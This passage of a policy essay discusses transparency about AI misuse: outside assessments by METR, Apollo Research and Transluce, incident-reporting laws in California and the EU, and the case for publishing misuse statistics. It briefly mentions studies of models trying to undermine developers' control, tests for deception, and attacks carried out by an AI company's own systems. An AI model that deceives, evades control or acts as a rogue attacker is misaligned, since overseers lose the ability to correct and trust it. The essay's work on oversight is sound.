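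METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), even though it had the right to veto publication at the time. However, those reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own risk report, so there was less to redact.

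Redactions on that scale would be a serious problem for a study of misuse trends, because readers would need the numbers to check the conclusion. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. A count of banned scammers would be unlikely to help them, so it should be easier to publish.

Outside assessors have narrower access at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations on November 16. According to OpenAI's text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use", which leaves out what customers do with ChatGPT. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine their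 developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Both kinds of access would matter in a study of misuse, because assessors would need to learn why investigators pursued some accounts and not others. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

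OpenAI has also committed to disclosing bad behavior by its own models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which the company published in September with six reports, sets out which examples it will disclose and what each report will include. The framework doesn't cover misuse by customers, but OpenAI could adopt similar rules for that. A company that decides what to report before it knows the results has less freedom to choose the cases that suit it.

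### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California Assembly analysis, they have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law is mainly about catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A scam center that ruins hundreds of families falls far below that threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover an attack carried out by OpenAI's own systems.

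The public can't request these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. But the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Its information will be combined and anonymized, and it may cover very few incidents.

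New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California announced its next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight in November, and further rules may follow there (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These can include a single death, serious harm to someone's health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a hospital might qualify, but the theft of someone's emails probably wouldn't. The act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports, and it obliges officials to protect confidential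 information.

Even if all these incident reports were public, they would be a poor measure of trends in misuse. They cover only harm that has already happened and that the developer knows about, so they leave out failed attempts. They also don't include the number of users or the dates when detection changed.

### Reasons against publishing more

Anthropic argues that it can't share everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. This is true, but these reasons apply much more to some columns of the table than to others.

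The best reason for caution about publishing the dates of detection changes and the results of test accounts is that they might warn attackers. If a company reveals that it catches 40 percent of hackers on one model and 5 percent on another, hackers will know which to use. The company could avoid most of this by publishing the figures six months late and leaving out how the detection works. A delay matters little for measuring a trend over several years. Determined attackers also learn a lot about safeguards by trying them, as Zhipu's employees did with Fable.

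Privacy is a smaller problem for the table, which contains only totals, unless those totals are tiny. If a developer reports one account banned for biological misuse on a particular model, the user's colleagues might guess whose it was. Statistical agencies deal with this by combining small groups or writing "fewer than ten". Privacy is a bigger obstacle to following the same actors over time, which requires keeping their conversations, and to matching actors between developers, which requires comparing their identities. The companies could hire an independent organization to do the matching and publish only the three numbers in the formula. Studies that rely on stored conversations would still miss customers with zero data retention.

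The number of active users for each model is commercially sensitive because competitors and investors would like to know it. A developer could instead publish flagged accounts per million users. Readers could then tell whether misuse became more common among users, but not whether the total number of attackers grew.

Legal risk mainly affects the column on success. If a company reports that 20 investigated accounts reached level four, the victims might sue. The gap between flagged and banned accounts could also create legal risk if someone later caused harm using an account that the company had flagged but left open. Requiring companies to publish any harm they find could discourage them from looking for it.

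Publishing the results of test accounts would help keep companies with good detection from looking worse than their competitors, because readers could see that a high number of bans came with a high detection rate. Alternatively, a regulator could collect the tables and publish only the totals for all companies, much as California will do with incidents. This would reduce the legal risk and the embarrassment, but readers could no longer compare companies' safeguards.
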